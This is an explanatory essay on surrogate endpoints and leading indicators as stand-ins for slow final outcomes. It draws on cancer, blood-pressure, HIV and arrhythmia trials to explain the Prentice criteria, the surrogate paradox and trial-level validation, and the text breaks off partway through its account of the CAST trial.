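# Surrogate endpoints and leading indicators as substitutes for slow outcome feedback

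## Slow outcomes and the early markers used in their place

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers take early in a clinical trial and use in place of the result patients care about, such as how long they live. Governments, investors and software companies make the same substitution. They judge a school programme by test scores, or a fund by its interim valuation, because the result they want to know about is years away. The practice is routine in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports in *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* that it approved 45 percent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 based on a surrogate endpoint. How far people can rely on such a measurement depends on the measurement and the kind of decision, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

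### One drug over nine years

In February 2015 the FDA approved the drug palbociclib, taken with an older hormone treatment called letrozole, for postmenopausal women with a common form of advanced breast cancer. The approval rested on PALOMA-1, a trial of 165 women whose main measure was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer measurably grows or spreads, or the patient dies. According to *Overall survival results from the randomized phase 2 study of palbociclib*, median progression-free survival was 20.2 months with both drugs and 10.2 months with letrozole alone.

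PALOMA-1 was a randomised trial, so chance decided who got the new drug. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes either from the treatment (the treatment effect) or from luck. To account for luck, researchers report a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes compatible with the data. The method behind a 95 percent interval captures the true effect in 95 of every 100 repetitions. Cancer researchers usually express the effect as a hazard ratio, the rate of deaths (or of progressions) in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group, so 1 means no difference. For progression in PALOMA-1 the ratio was 0.49, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.75, so even the smallest effect in that range is a 25 percent reduction in the rate of progression.

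A larger trial of 666 women, PALOMA-2, was already running, and its early result agreed with the smaller trial's. The review *Overcoming endocrine resistance in metastatic hormone receptor-positive breast cancer* reports median progression-free survival of 24.8 months against 14.5. Based on PALOMA-2, the FDA converted the first approval to a regular one.

In January 2024, Slamon, Diéras and colleagues reported the survival result in *Overall Survival With Palbociclib Plus Letrozole in Advanced Breast Cancer*. After a median follow-up of 90 months, 405 of the women had died. Median survival was 53.9 months with palbociclib and 51.2 months without it. The hazard ratio was 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 22 percent fall in the death rate to an 18 percent rise.

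This does not show that palbociclib fails to prolong life. The investigators had sized the trial to detect a hazard ratio of 0.74 or lower, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. They had also lost track of 21 percent of the comparison group, compared with 13 percent of the palbociclib group. When they traced some of the missing women, the hazard ratio changed to 0.92, and its confidence interval still included 1. More than a quarter of the comparison women who stopped their trial treatment went on to take palbociclib or a similar drug. Slamon and colleagues think the 2015 approval probably contributed to women leaving the trial early. If they are right, approving the drug on the early result made its effect on survival harder to measure.

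Women on palbociclib went longer before needing chemotherapy (a median of 38.1 months versus 29.8), which many patients would count as a benefit in itself. But nearly nine years after the approval, doctors still did not know whether the drug, which delays the cancer's growth, also lengthens life.

### The terms

Survival is the final outcome here, the result the prescription is meant to achieve. Progression-free survival is an early marker, meaning anything people measure sooner and use to judge the effect on the final outcome. A surrogate endpoint is an early marker used this way in a clinical trial. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016), the standard US reference, defines it as an endpoint used in place of a direct measurement of how patients feel, function or survive. Economists more often work with leading indicators, statistics that tend to change before the quantity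 they want to forecast. For example, builders obtain permits before they hire crews and buy materials, so a fall in building permits tends to come before a fall in construction.

The FDA grades surrogate endpoints by the evidence behind them. A validated surrogate has a clear biological mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the marker predicts a specific benefit to patients. A company can use it to get ordinary approval without showing the benefit directly. A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit is supported by a good mechanism or good epidemiology but has too little clinical data to be validated. It can support accelerated approval, which requires the company to confirm the benefit in a later trial. The same measurement can receive different grades for different uses. In the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*,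 lasting tumour shrinkage appears under both kinds of approval, depending on factors such as the disease, the size and duration of the effect, and the other treatments available.

### Predicting the patient and predicting the treatment

Patients whose tumours shrink on treatment live longer than patients whose tumours do not, but it does not follow that a drug which shrinks more tumours will make patients live longer. The patients who respond may have had milder disease all along. The drug may also affect survival in ways that a scan does not detect, such as by damaging the heart.

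A prognostic marker predicts who will do well or badly, whether or not changing the marker changes the outcome. A surrogate must meet a stricter condition, that when a treatment changes the marker, the outcome also changes by a predictable amount. The statistician Ross Prentice stated this condition formally in 1989. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) illustrates the difference with checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that work through the immune system. Tumour response is a weak basis for telling a patient that one of these drugs will prolong her life. Across 24 randomised trials, the correlation between a drug's effect on tumour response and its effect on survival was 0.57, where 1 would be perfect prediction, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.89.

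HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, and a patient's CD4 count is a good predictor of how the illness will progress. In *Surrogate endpoints*, Ellenberg (1993) describes the result of Concorde, a large placebo-controlled trial of the drug zidovudine in infected people who had no symptoms yet. The drug changed patients' CD4 counts but not the rate at which they fell ill or died.

### Forecasting, choosing and certifying

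How good a marker has to be depends on what someone wants to do with it.

Forecasting is the least demanding use of a marker. A doctor telling a patient what to expect needs only a prognostic marker, one that correlates with the outcome in similar patients under similar care. The CD4 count met this requirement even though it failed as a surrogate in the Concorde trial.

A marker can help choose between options if the better one usually scores higher on it, even if it misestimates the size of every effect. Errors also do less harm if a further test follows. Drug companies use tumour response in small early trials to decide which compounds to test in a large trial, and an ineffective compound that passes will probably fail later. Ellenberg distinguishes this screening, where early endpoints are widely used, from definitive judgements of whether a drug works, where they are controversial. Similarly,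 DeMets and colleagues accept unvalidated markers in proof-of-concept trials but want direct measures of patient benefit in the trials that decide approval.

Certifying means declaring, on the marker alone, that a decision was good. A correct ranking is not enough for this, because the best of ten drugs may still do more harm than good. The marker has to show the direction of the effect correctly and estimate its size accurately enough to weigh against cost and side effects, including side effects the marker does not measure. It has to do so for the particular case, not just on average across many cases. No later test will reveal a mistake, because the marker was used to avoid that test. Progression-free survival was a good reason to take palbociclib into a larger trial, but it was inadequate for certifying that the drug lengthens life.

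### Blood pressure and HIV viral load

Some markers do support certification, and blood pressure is the usual example. Lowering high blood pressure gives a patient no immediate benefit, as Ellenberg points out, but doctors and regulators accept blood pressure as a marker because several kinds of evidence agree. Large studies that followed healthy people over time linked high blood pressure to strokes and heart attacks. Randomised trials then showed that drugs that lower it prevent some of these, and the reduction in strokes was close to what the earlier studies had predicted. The drugs tested work in quite different ways, so the benefit is less likely to come from some other property of one drug. The FDA therefore accepts blood pressure as an endpoint for hypertension treatments, whatever their mechanism.

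Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, examined 18 trials that compared a drug with placebo or no treatment. They measured how well the difference in blood pressure between the two groups accounted for the difference in strokes. Systolic pressure, the higher figure in a reading, explained 41 percent of the variation from trial to trial, and diastolic pressure, the lower figure, explained 64 percent. They also calculated that a new drug would have to lower systolic pressure by 7.1 millimetres of mercury relative to the comparison group, or diastolic pressure by 2.4, before one could confidently predict any reduction in strokes.

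When they repeated the analysis for deaths, whether from cardiovascular disease or from all causes, they could not find a threshold. Eighteen trials may be too few to reveal one. The Biomarker Working Group lists mortality among the outcomes that blood pressure predicts, but on these data the case for strokes is much stronger. Individual drugs can also depart from the pattern. Atenolol lowers blood pressure in the arm as well as rival drugs do but prevents fewer cardiovascular events. *An introduction to biomarkers* suggests this may be because it lowers pressure in the aorta less.

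Viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood, has a similar standing. The FDA grants ordinary approval to HIV drugs that push it below the level of detection. Part of the reason is that viral load measures the virus itself, which antiviral drugs attack, whereas a CD4 count measures damage the virus has done. Such a mechanistic link is seldom enough on its own. In *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), the Biomarker Working Group usually asks for several randomised trials in which the effect on the marker predicted the effect on patients. It counts viral load among the validated markers but does not review the individual HIV trials. The FDA also accepts viral load more narrowly than blood pressure. Its table ties viral load to antiviral drugs, and a treatment that helped patients in some other way would need its own evidence.

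Establishing this kind of trust takes many long, large trials. The 18 trials that Lassere and colleagues used enrolled almost 100,000 people in total, for average periods of one to eight years. *How Much Lowering of Blood Pressure Is Required to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* describes a later pooled analysis of 48 trials and 344,716 participants. Because of such trials, developers of new blood pressure drugs can now run short, small ones.

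### What waiting costs, and what acting early costs

Final outcomes take a long time to observe and often provide statistically weak evidence. Mauro (2025) reports median survival of 81.1 months with alectinib, a lung cancer drug, and 54.2 months with an older drug, but the confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.56 to 1.08, so it included the possibility of no difference. Trials need many patients to settle such questions. One British trial in mild hypertension enrolled 17,354 people and lasted five years. Waiting can also make a treatment's effect harder to measure, because patients die of unrelated causes or, as in PALOMA-2, move on to other treatments.

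While a trial waits for survival results, patients outside it go without the drug. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had gained 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months each. Any such figure depends on a guess about what would have happened under later approval. Single cases are easier to check. The FDA approved tarlatamab for an aggressive lung cancer in May 2024 because tumours shrank in 40 percent of patients. The later trial randomised 509 people and had survival as its main outcome, according to the FDA. OncLive's *FDA grants full approval to tarlatamab* reports that patients on tarlatamab lived a median of 13.6 months, compared with 8.3 months for those on chemotherapy. Waiting for that result would have meant withholding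 a drug that works. Progression-free survival improved by only one month in the same trial, so that marker would have understated the survival benefit.

The worst risk of acting on an early marker is harm on a large scale. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a sign of danger in such patients. DeMets and colleagues write that hundreds of thousands of people a year were taking them when a placebo-controlled trial showed that the drugs tripled the death rate. More often, patients receive a treatment that has side effects and no compensating benefit. In PALOMA-2, 82 percent of the women on palbociclib developed a shortage of white blood cells, against 6 percent of the others. Relying on a marker can also mean rejecting a good treatment. Ellenberg gives the example of interferon gamma, which prevented serious infections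 in patients with a rare immune disorder without changing the laboratory markers that researchers had expected it to work through.

When a disease kills quickly, researchers mostly don't have to choose between waiting for the outcome and relying on an early marker, because a survival trial finishes soon enough. Markers are most attractive when the outcome is slowest, which is also when researchers have had the fewest chances to check whether the marker predicted the outcome correctly.

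### The same substitution outside medicine

In social policy, the usual early marker is a test score. A preschool programme may aim to raise children's earnings in adulthood, but evaluators would have to wait twenty years or more to observe those earnings, so they compare the test scores of children who attended with those of children who did not. Test scores are prognostic, in that children with higher scores tend to earn more as adults, but this does not establish whether a programme that raises scores will also raise earnings.

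Investors in private equity funds, which buy companies and sell them years later, learn their realised return only after the sales. Until then they rely on interim valuations of the companies the fund still holds. The fund's manager usually produces these estimates and has an interest in how they look.

Developers of AI systems rely on evaluation scores, which measure how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks and are often available within hours. A good score may be a fair guide to how the model will do on similar tasks. But if the model will choose research projects or investments whose results take years to appear, the score is an early marker, and someone has to establish that it predicts how those choices turn out.

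## The theory of when a marker can replace an outcome

Until the late 1980s, researchers usually justified a surrogate endpoint by its strong correlation with the outcome it replaced. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed a stricter standard, and most later theory is either an extension or a criticism of it.

### Prentice's definition and criteria

Under Prentice's definition, a marker is a surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects the marker is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Let Z stand for the treatment a patient receives, S for the marker and T for the final outcome. P(T | Z) is the distribution of outcomes among patients on treatment Z, and P(T) is the distribution among all patients in the trial. The definition is then:

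P(S | Z) = P(S) if and only if P(T | Z) = P(T)

Under Prentice's definition, the treatment changes the marker exactly when it changes the outcome. This covers only whether an effect exists, so a marker can meet the definition and still mislead people about the effect's size or even its direction. Prentice chose a yes-or-no link because he thought it would be much easier to apply than a quantitative one.

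Checking the definition directly would take many trials that measured both marker and outcome, so statisticians use four criteria instead. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write them this way:

1. P(S | Z) ≠ P(S): the treatment changes the marker.
2. P(T | Z) ≠ P(T): the treatment changes the outcome.
3. P(T | S) ≠ P(T): the marker is prognostic.
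4. P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S): for patients with the same marker value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The fourth criterion does most of the work. It is also the strict meaning of individual-level surrogacy, that within a trial the outcome depends on the treatment only through the marker. Its role becomes clear if one splits the outcome up by marker value:

P(T | Z) = the sum, over all values of S, of P(T | S, Z) × P(S | Z)

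The first factor is the risk at a given marker value, and the second is the share of patients who have that value. Under the fourth criterion, the first factor does not depend on the treatment, so the treatment can change the outcome only by changing the share of patients with each marker value.

The reverse inference, from an effect on the marker to an effect on the outcome, requires the third criterion and the further assumption that changes in the marker don't cancel out in their effect on average risk. A drug might move some patients to safer values and others to more dangerous ones, leaving the average risk unchanged. This can't happen when the marker and the outcome are both yes-or-no measures, and Buyse and colleagues point out that the criteria are equivalent to the definition only in that case.

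Prentice's main example shows how hard the fourth criterion is to meet. Some of his colleagues wanted to evaluate breast cancer screening without waiting for deaths, and one candidate marker was a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer. The criterion requires that women without this diagnosis have the same risk of dying of breast cancer whether or not they attended screening, so the definition of "advanced" must be broad enough to include nearly every dangerous tumour. Women with the diagnosis must also have the same risk whether or not they attended screening, which requires a narrow definition, because a broad one would include tumours that screening catches at a more treatable stage.

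Under this criterion, a marker that is valid for one treatment may not be valid for another. Prentice wrote that blood pressure readings might serve as a surrogate when comparing two blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking records could substitute for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking classes, but would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent the disease.

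Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding markers that qualify. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the treated group's blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits improved, but deaths from heart disease did not fall as expected. A man who brought his blood pressure down to normal with tablets last year may not have the same risk as a man whose blood pressure has always been normal, because the first man already has decades of damage.

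### Why the fourth criterion is hard to verify

When a finished trial has recorded both the marker and the outcome, the natural check is to estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome, then estimate it again among patients with the same marker value to see whether the effect disappears. But failing to find a remaining effect is weak evidence that there is none, and the evidence is weaker in smaller trials. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015) argue in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* that the criteria may be able to rule out a poor marker but can never validate a good one. The second criterion also poses a practical problem, because it requires a clear effect on the final outcome, and a trial that has already shown one has little further need of a surrogate.

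Freedman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that researchers estimate the proportion of a treatment's effect that the marker explains, instead of testing whether the marker explains all of it. Buyse and colleagues tried this on two large trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with log time to progression as the marker and log survival time as the outcome. Adding a third drug raised log survival time by an estimated 0.149, or about 16 percent longer survival. Among patients with the same time to progression, the drug's estimated effect was −0.051. The proportion explained was therefore 1 − (−0.051 / 0.149), or 134 percent, with a confidence interval from 73 to 195 percent. In a smaller trial of an eye disease, the interval ran from −19 to 141 percent. A proportion that can be negative or exceed 100 percent is hard to interpret, and the estimates in these trials were also too imprecise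 to show whether the marker captured the whole effect.

A bigger trial would narrow the interval but would not remove the bias from comparing patients with the same marker value. Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, but the marker is measured later, and patients who share a value are no longer alike. Untreated patients with a good reading reached it without the drug, so they tend to be healthier. Treated patients with a good reading also include sicker patients whom the drug brought up to that level. If general health also affects survival other than through the marker, the treated patients with a good reading will die sooner than the untreated ones, and the drug will seem to do some harm outside the marker even when it works entirely through it. The same bias could hide a real benefit that bypasses the marker, and then a poor marker would pass the check.

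Adjusting for patients' initial health helps only if the investigators measured the right things. In *Hard, harder, hardest*, Wolfson and Henn (2014) argue that choosing what to measure is especially difficult for new biomarkers, because researchers often understand them too poorly to know what to adjust for. In *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026) use a version of the fourth criterion that compares patients with the same marker value and baseline characteristics X: P(T | S, X, Z) = P(T | S, X). They still call it a strong restriction whose plausibility is hard to assess, and show that estimates relying on it can be biased when it fails. Economists make the same assumption when they use a surrogate index, a prediction of the final outcome from several early markers.

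### Four ways a marker can fail

If statistics alone cannot confirm the fourth criterion, the argument must also rely on knowledge of the disease and the treatment. In *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 1996), Fleming and DeMets used four causal diagrams to classify the ways a marker can fail. DeMets's *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* reprints them beside a diagram of the favourable case, where a single causal chain runs from the disease through the marker to the outcome and the treatment acts on that chain.

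In diagram A, the disease causes the marker and the outcome separately, so the marker is not on the path from disease to outcome. For example, a bacterial infection causes both a fever and lasting damage. Aspirin lowers the fever without affecting the bacteria.

In Diagram B, the disease harms patients by several routes, only one of which runs through the marker, and the treatment blocks only that route. For example, a drug that lowers cholesterol does nothing about the harm from smoking. The marker is a real cause of the outcome, but anyone who treats it as the only cause will expect too much of the drug.

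In diagram C, the treatment works by a route that bypasses the marker or barely changes it, so a real effect doesn't show up in the marker. Interferon gamma fits this pattern because it prevented serious infections without changing the expected laboratory markers.

In diagram D the treatment also affects patients in ways unrelated to the disease process. Statins and hormone therapy after the menopause both lower cholesterol. Statins reduce heart attacks and strokes, but hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin increased cardiac events in a large randomised trial. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) suggests that the hormones may make blood in the coronary arteries clot more readily.

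Real treatments can combine several of these patterns. The diagrams are useful as a list of things to look for, but researchers can draw only the mechanisms they know about, so a diagram for a new drug will leave out any unexpected ones.

### The surrogate paradox

In diagram D, a drug can improve a marker that is associated with longer survival and still increase deaths. *Criteria for surrogate end points* named this the surrogate paradox and showed that several formal definitions of a surrogate, including the statistical one, do not rule it out.

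A simple numerical example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of untreated patients have a good marker and half have a bad one. Of those with a good marker, 2 percent die, and of those with a bad marker, 6 percent die, so the overall death rate is 4 percent. A new drug gives 90 percent of patients a good marker, but it also damages another organ, which adds 4 percentage points to every patient's risk of death. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in each situation.

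| | Without the drug | With the drug, as the marker predicts | With the drug, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good marker | 500 | 900 | 900 |
| Deaths among them | 10 (2%) | 18 (2%) | 54 (6%) |
| Patients with a bad marker | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 30 (6%) | 6 (6%) | 10 (10%) |
| All deaths | 40 (4%) | 24 (2.4%) | 64 (6.4%) |

Based on the marker, the drug should prevent 16 deaths per 1,000 patients, but it causes 24. The marker still has good prognostic value. Among treated patients, 6 percent of those with a good reading die, compared with 10 percent of those with a bad one, so a doctor who looked only at treated patients would see nothing wrong.

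A direct harm smaller than 4 points could still make the drug worse than no treatment. Moving 40 percent of patients from a 6 percent risk to a 2 percent risk lowers the overall death rate by 1.6 points, so any direct harm above that outweighs the benefit. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 20 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change in the marker, but about 1,340 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the rise in deaths from a 4-point harm. Something close to this happened with the drugs for irregular heartbeats.

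Even a marker that correlates perfectly with the outcome can be a poor substitute for it. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* considers a trial in which plotting outcome against marker gives a straight line for each group. If the treated group's line is steeper, its average marker value can be lower while its average outcome is higher. The paper's example is adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 untreated people develop adenomas and 20 of these become cancers. A drug that prevents 80 harmless adenomas and none of the dangerous ones cuts the number of adenomas by 40 percent but prevents no cancers. If it also makes a few of the remaining growths more dangerous, the number of cancers rises. The paper reports a similar pattern in a trial of finasteride, where fewer of the treated men developed prostate cancer but a larger share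 of their cancers were high-grade.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified three routes to the paradox. The first is direct harm, as in the table.

The second is confounding, where a third factor creates the link between marker and outcome. Suppose robust people tend to have a high reading on some test, and a high reading is itself slightly harmful. Robust people live longer, so high readings go with long life in every survey. But a drug that raises everyone's reading would shorten their lives, even if it had no side effects on other organs.

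In the third route, the treatment improves the marker in people whose risk hardly depends on it and worsens it in people whose risk depends on it heavily. For example, a score might correspond to a risk of death of 40 percent at 0, 10 percent at 2, 2 percent at 5 and 1 percent at 7. Of 1,000 untreated patients, 800 score 5 and 200 score 2, and 36 of them die. A drug raises the first group's score to 7 and lowers the second group's to 0. The average score improves from 4.4 to 5.6, but deaths rise from 36 to 88. Prentice's fourth criterion holds because the risk at each score is the same with and without the drug. His definition also holds because the drug affects both the marker and the outcome, even though it improves the average score and increases deaths.

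MacCormick and colleagues recommend asking whether each of the three routes applies to a proposed marker. If the answer to each is "probably not", people can trust the marker more. They acknowledge that the answers are subjective and depend on what researchers already know about the biology. A "yes" does not prove the marker wrong, since a small direct harm may leave a large benefit intact.

### Comparing patients by what their marker would have been

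Much of the difficulty comes from comparing patients who share a marker value after treatment. In 2002 Frangakis and Rubin proposed a way round this, called principal stratification. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, each patient has two potential results, one for each treatment in the trial, but only one is ever observed. A patient's two potential marker values together define their stratum. If the marker can only be good or bad, there are four strata: patients whose marker would be good either way, bad either way, good only on the drug, or good only without it. The treatment cannot change a patient's stratum, so randomisation still balances the treatment groups within each stratum.

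For a good surrogate, the treatment should have little or no effect on the outcome in strata where it leaves the marker unchanged, and some effect in strata where it changes the marker. The marker in the table would fail this test for the harmful drug, because the drug raises the death rate from 2 to 6 percent among patients whose marker is good with or without it.

Nobody can tell who these patients are. Of the 900 treated patients with a good marker, some would have had it anyway and others have it because of the drug. Even if we assume that the drug never worsens anyone's marker, which puts 500 patients in the first group and 400 in the second, all 54 deaths could have occurred in either group. The treated death rate in the first group could therefore be anything from 0 to 10.8 percent. Without the drug it is 2 percent, so the data are compatible with either modest benefit or severe harm.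 Statisticians call the treated death rate in this group not identifiable, because even an infinite amount of data of the same kind would not determine it.

Extra assumptions can help. Wolfson and Henn discuss markers that take the same value in every untreated patient, such as the blood level of a substance that the body makes only from the drug. Researchers can then tell a treated patient's stratum but not an untreated patient's, so they still cannot calculate the effect within each stratum without a further assumption. Other causal definitions have the same weakness. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, point out that even infinitely many randomised trials could not show how the effect on a person's marker relates to the effect on that person's outcome. They add that most surrogacy criteria in the literature are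 unidentifiable.

### Trial-level surrogacy

Average effects are easier to estimate. A randomised trial that follows patients to the end gives fair estimates of the treatment's average effects on the marker and the outcome, without comparing patients who share a marker value. In 2000, Buyse and colleagues proposed studying how these two effects are related across trials.

A single trial gives only one pair of numbers. In the ovarian cancer data, the effect on log time to progression was 0.228 and the effect on log survival was 0.149, a ratio of 0.65. Someone could multiply the next drug's effect on progression by 0.65 to predict its effect on survival, but this assumes that all such drugs lie on one straight line through zero. With many trials, statisticians can test that assumption. They call the effect on the marker in trial i αᵢ and the effect on the outcome βᵢ, and fit a line:

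βᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁αᵢ + errorᵢ

The trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in the βs that the line accounts for. It is 1 if the effect on the marker predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and 0 if it has no predictive value. Each α and β is an estimate, so a careful analysis separates random error within trials from real differences between trials.

Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, applied the method to ten trials with 10,255 patients who had early disease. The marker was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. The fitted line was:

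log hazard ratio for survival = 0.02 + 0.97 × log hazard ratio for disease-free survival

The correlation between the two effects was 0.94, or an R-squared of about 0.88. If a new treatment has a hazard ratio of 0.80 for disease-free survival, the regression line predicts 0.82 for overall survival.

That prediction needs a margin of error, since trials scatter around the line and the line itself is uncertain. A band around the line shows where 95 percent of new trials should fall. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed judging a marker by its surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the marker for which the whole band lies on the side of benefit. On the log scale, where negative numbers mean benefit, it is the α that solves λ₀ + λ₁α + w = 0, where w is half the width of the band at that point. In early colorectal cancer, the surrogate threshold effect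 was a hazard ratio of 0.93. At that value, the line predicts a hazard ratio for survival of about 0.95, and the upper edge of the band just reaches 1.

The new trial's result is also uncertain, so its entire confidence interval has to lie beyond the threshold. An estimate of 0.85 with an interval from 0.75 to 0.96 would not be enough. The minimum reductions in blood pressure that Lassere and colleagues calculated for strokes are thresholds of this kind. A threshold is often more useful than an R-squared because trial designers learn from it how large an effect on the marker they need to find.

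Both measures can depend heavily on a few trials. For advanced colorectal cancer, with progression-free survival as the marker, Buyse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 across ten trials and a threshold of 0.86. One trial of 150 patients had very large effects on both progression-free and overall survival. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.74 and the threshold became a stricter 0.77. They found no fault in the trial and did not think excluding it was justified. When they instead used a form of regression that gives extreme trials less influence, the slope of the fitted line dropped from 0.81 to 0.45. For a drug with a progression hazard ratio of 0.80, the first line predicts a survival hazard ratio of 0.86 and the second predicts 0.94. The predicted gain in survival is therefore either useful or very small, depending on how the analyst treats one small trial.

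A high R-squared also does not guarantee that a treatment's effects on the marker and the outcome have the same sign. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how to calculate the chance that a new trial will show the paradox, which depends on the typical size of the effects as well as their correlation. Suppose that the true effects of a class of treatments follow a bell curve centred on zero for both marker and outcome, with a correlation of 0.9 (an R-squared of 0.81). About one in seven of the treatments that improve the marker will make the outcome worse. If most treatments in the class have large benefits, the risk is much lower at the same correlation.

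One can test the predictions directly by hiding one trial's final result, predicting it from that trial's marker and all the other trials, and comparing the two. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, do this for each trial in turn and count how often the observed result falls inside the predicted interval. This is a fairer test than R-squared, which measures how well a line fits the same trials used to draw it.

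### When one level holds without the other

Researchers who work with many trials usually measure individual-level surrogacy more loosely than Prentice did, by how strongly the marker and outcome are associated among patients. A marker can do very well on this measure and have no value at the trial level. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from women who take drugs for breast cancer before surgery. Some have a pathological complete response, meaning that tissue samples taken at surgery show no remaining cancer. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, these women had a hazard ratio of 0.44 for later recurrence and similar events, compared with the others. Yet the trial-level R-squared was 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.25, so how much a drug raised the rate of complete response barely predicted how much it reduced recurrences.

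Confounding by milder disease and direct effects of the drug are both likely explanations, but Buyse and colleagues think the most important reason is that doctors act on the marker. A surgeon who finds remaining cancer may recommend stronger treatment. The group with fewer complete responses then receives more of that treatment and, if it works, catches up. The link between the drug's effects on the marker and on the outcome can then disappear, even if the marker is a perfect surrogate when the drug is used alone.

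Meeting Prentice's stricter condition in every trial would not guarantee a good fit across trials either. Even if the treatment acted only through the marker, the same improvement in the marker might extend life by two months in one trial and six in another, because the patients or the later treatments differed. A single line relating effects on the marker to effects on survival would then fit the trials poorly.

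The opposite, less familiar case is a marker that predicts benefit across trials but not within them. Suppose a family of drugs relieves a disease and also causes dry mouth, with the stronger drugs doing more of both. Which patients get a dry mouth depends on their salivary glands, which have no bearing on how well the drug works for them. Within any one trial, dryness would not predict who recovers, and Prentice's fourth criterion would fail. Across trials, average dryness would track average benefit almost perfectly, because both depend on the drug's strength. Someone choosing among these drugs could therefore use dryness as a marker, but it would not work for a new drug that relieved the disease without affecting the mouth.

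### Whether a new treatment resembles the old ones

All of these methods assume that a relationship found with past treatments will hold for a new one. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* calls this the fundamental assumption behind every approach it reviews. The band around a regression line covers the scatter among treatments like those in the earlier trials, but it doesn't allow for a different kind of treatment. No calculation on the earlier trials can show whether the new treatment is like the old ones. For example, a line fitted to the cholesterol results of statin trials would have predicted fewer cardiac events with hormone therapy, but trials of hormone therapy did not find that reduction.

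The relationship can also change while the disease and the marker stay the same. In advanced colorectal cancer, ten trials from the years when fluorouracil-based drugs were the only second-line treatments gave an R-squared of 0.98 for progression-free survival. A later analysis of 22 trials gave 0.46. Buyse and colleagues cite the difference as an example of how new treatments after progression can weaken the link. They also warn that a drug with a new mechanism may have quite different direct and indirect effects on survival. The 2008 analysis included the same warning, because its trials tested conventional chemotherapy. Its investigators wanted to repeat the work with the antibody drugs then reaching the market.

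The assumption is easier to accept when the earlier trials varied. Buyse and colleagues argued in 2000 that a relationship that stays constant across different patients, trial designs and treatments should raise confidence in a marker. Prentice thought that a marker validated in a comparison of standard mammography with no screening might also serve for other mammography programmes.

Deciding how far to extend a marker means choosing a decision class, the set of decisions similar enough that a link between marker and outcome learned on some of them applies to the rest. If the class is one family of drugs for one stage of one cancer, the similarity is easier to defend, but there may be only a handful of trials for estimating the link. A broader class includes more trials, but the next treatment can differ from them in more ways. Biological knowledge can make one choice of class more reasonable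 than another, but researchers can find out whether a new treatment belonged in the class only by following its patients to the final outcome.

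## Randomised trials that measured both the marker and the outcome

When a trial measures both the marker and the final outcome, researchers can compare the treatment's effects on each in the same patients. The best-known trial of this kind tested drugs that doctors widely prescribed for irregular heartbeats in the 1980s.

### Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack

These drugs suppress extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Nobody knew whether suppressing these beats after a heart attack saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested three of the drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Every patient first tried active treatment while a portable monitor recorded their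 heartbeat. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients (75 percent), and the investigators randomised only these patients, to either active drug or placebo.

The drugs had already controlled the heartbeat of every patient in the comparison, so a failure to respond could not explain a bad result. The investigators identified these responders before randomisation, which also avoided the bias that comes from comparing patients by a marker measured afterwards.

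After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). The relative risk was 2.5 (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped that part of the trial.

Doctors treating individual patients had little chance of noticing the harm. Fainting, heart failure, chest pain and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so milder complications gave no warning. A doctor with twenty such patients on the drugs would have seen about one extra death in ten months, and some such patients die even without the drugs.

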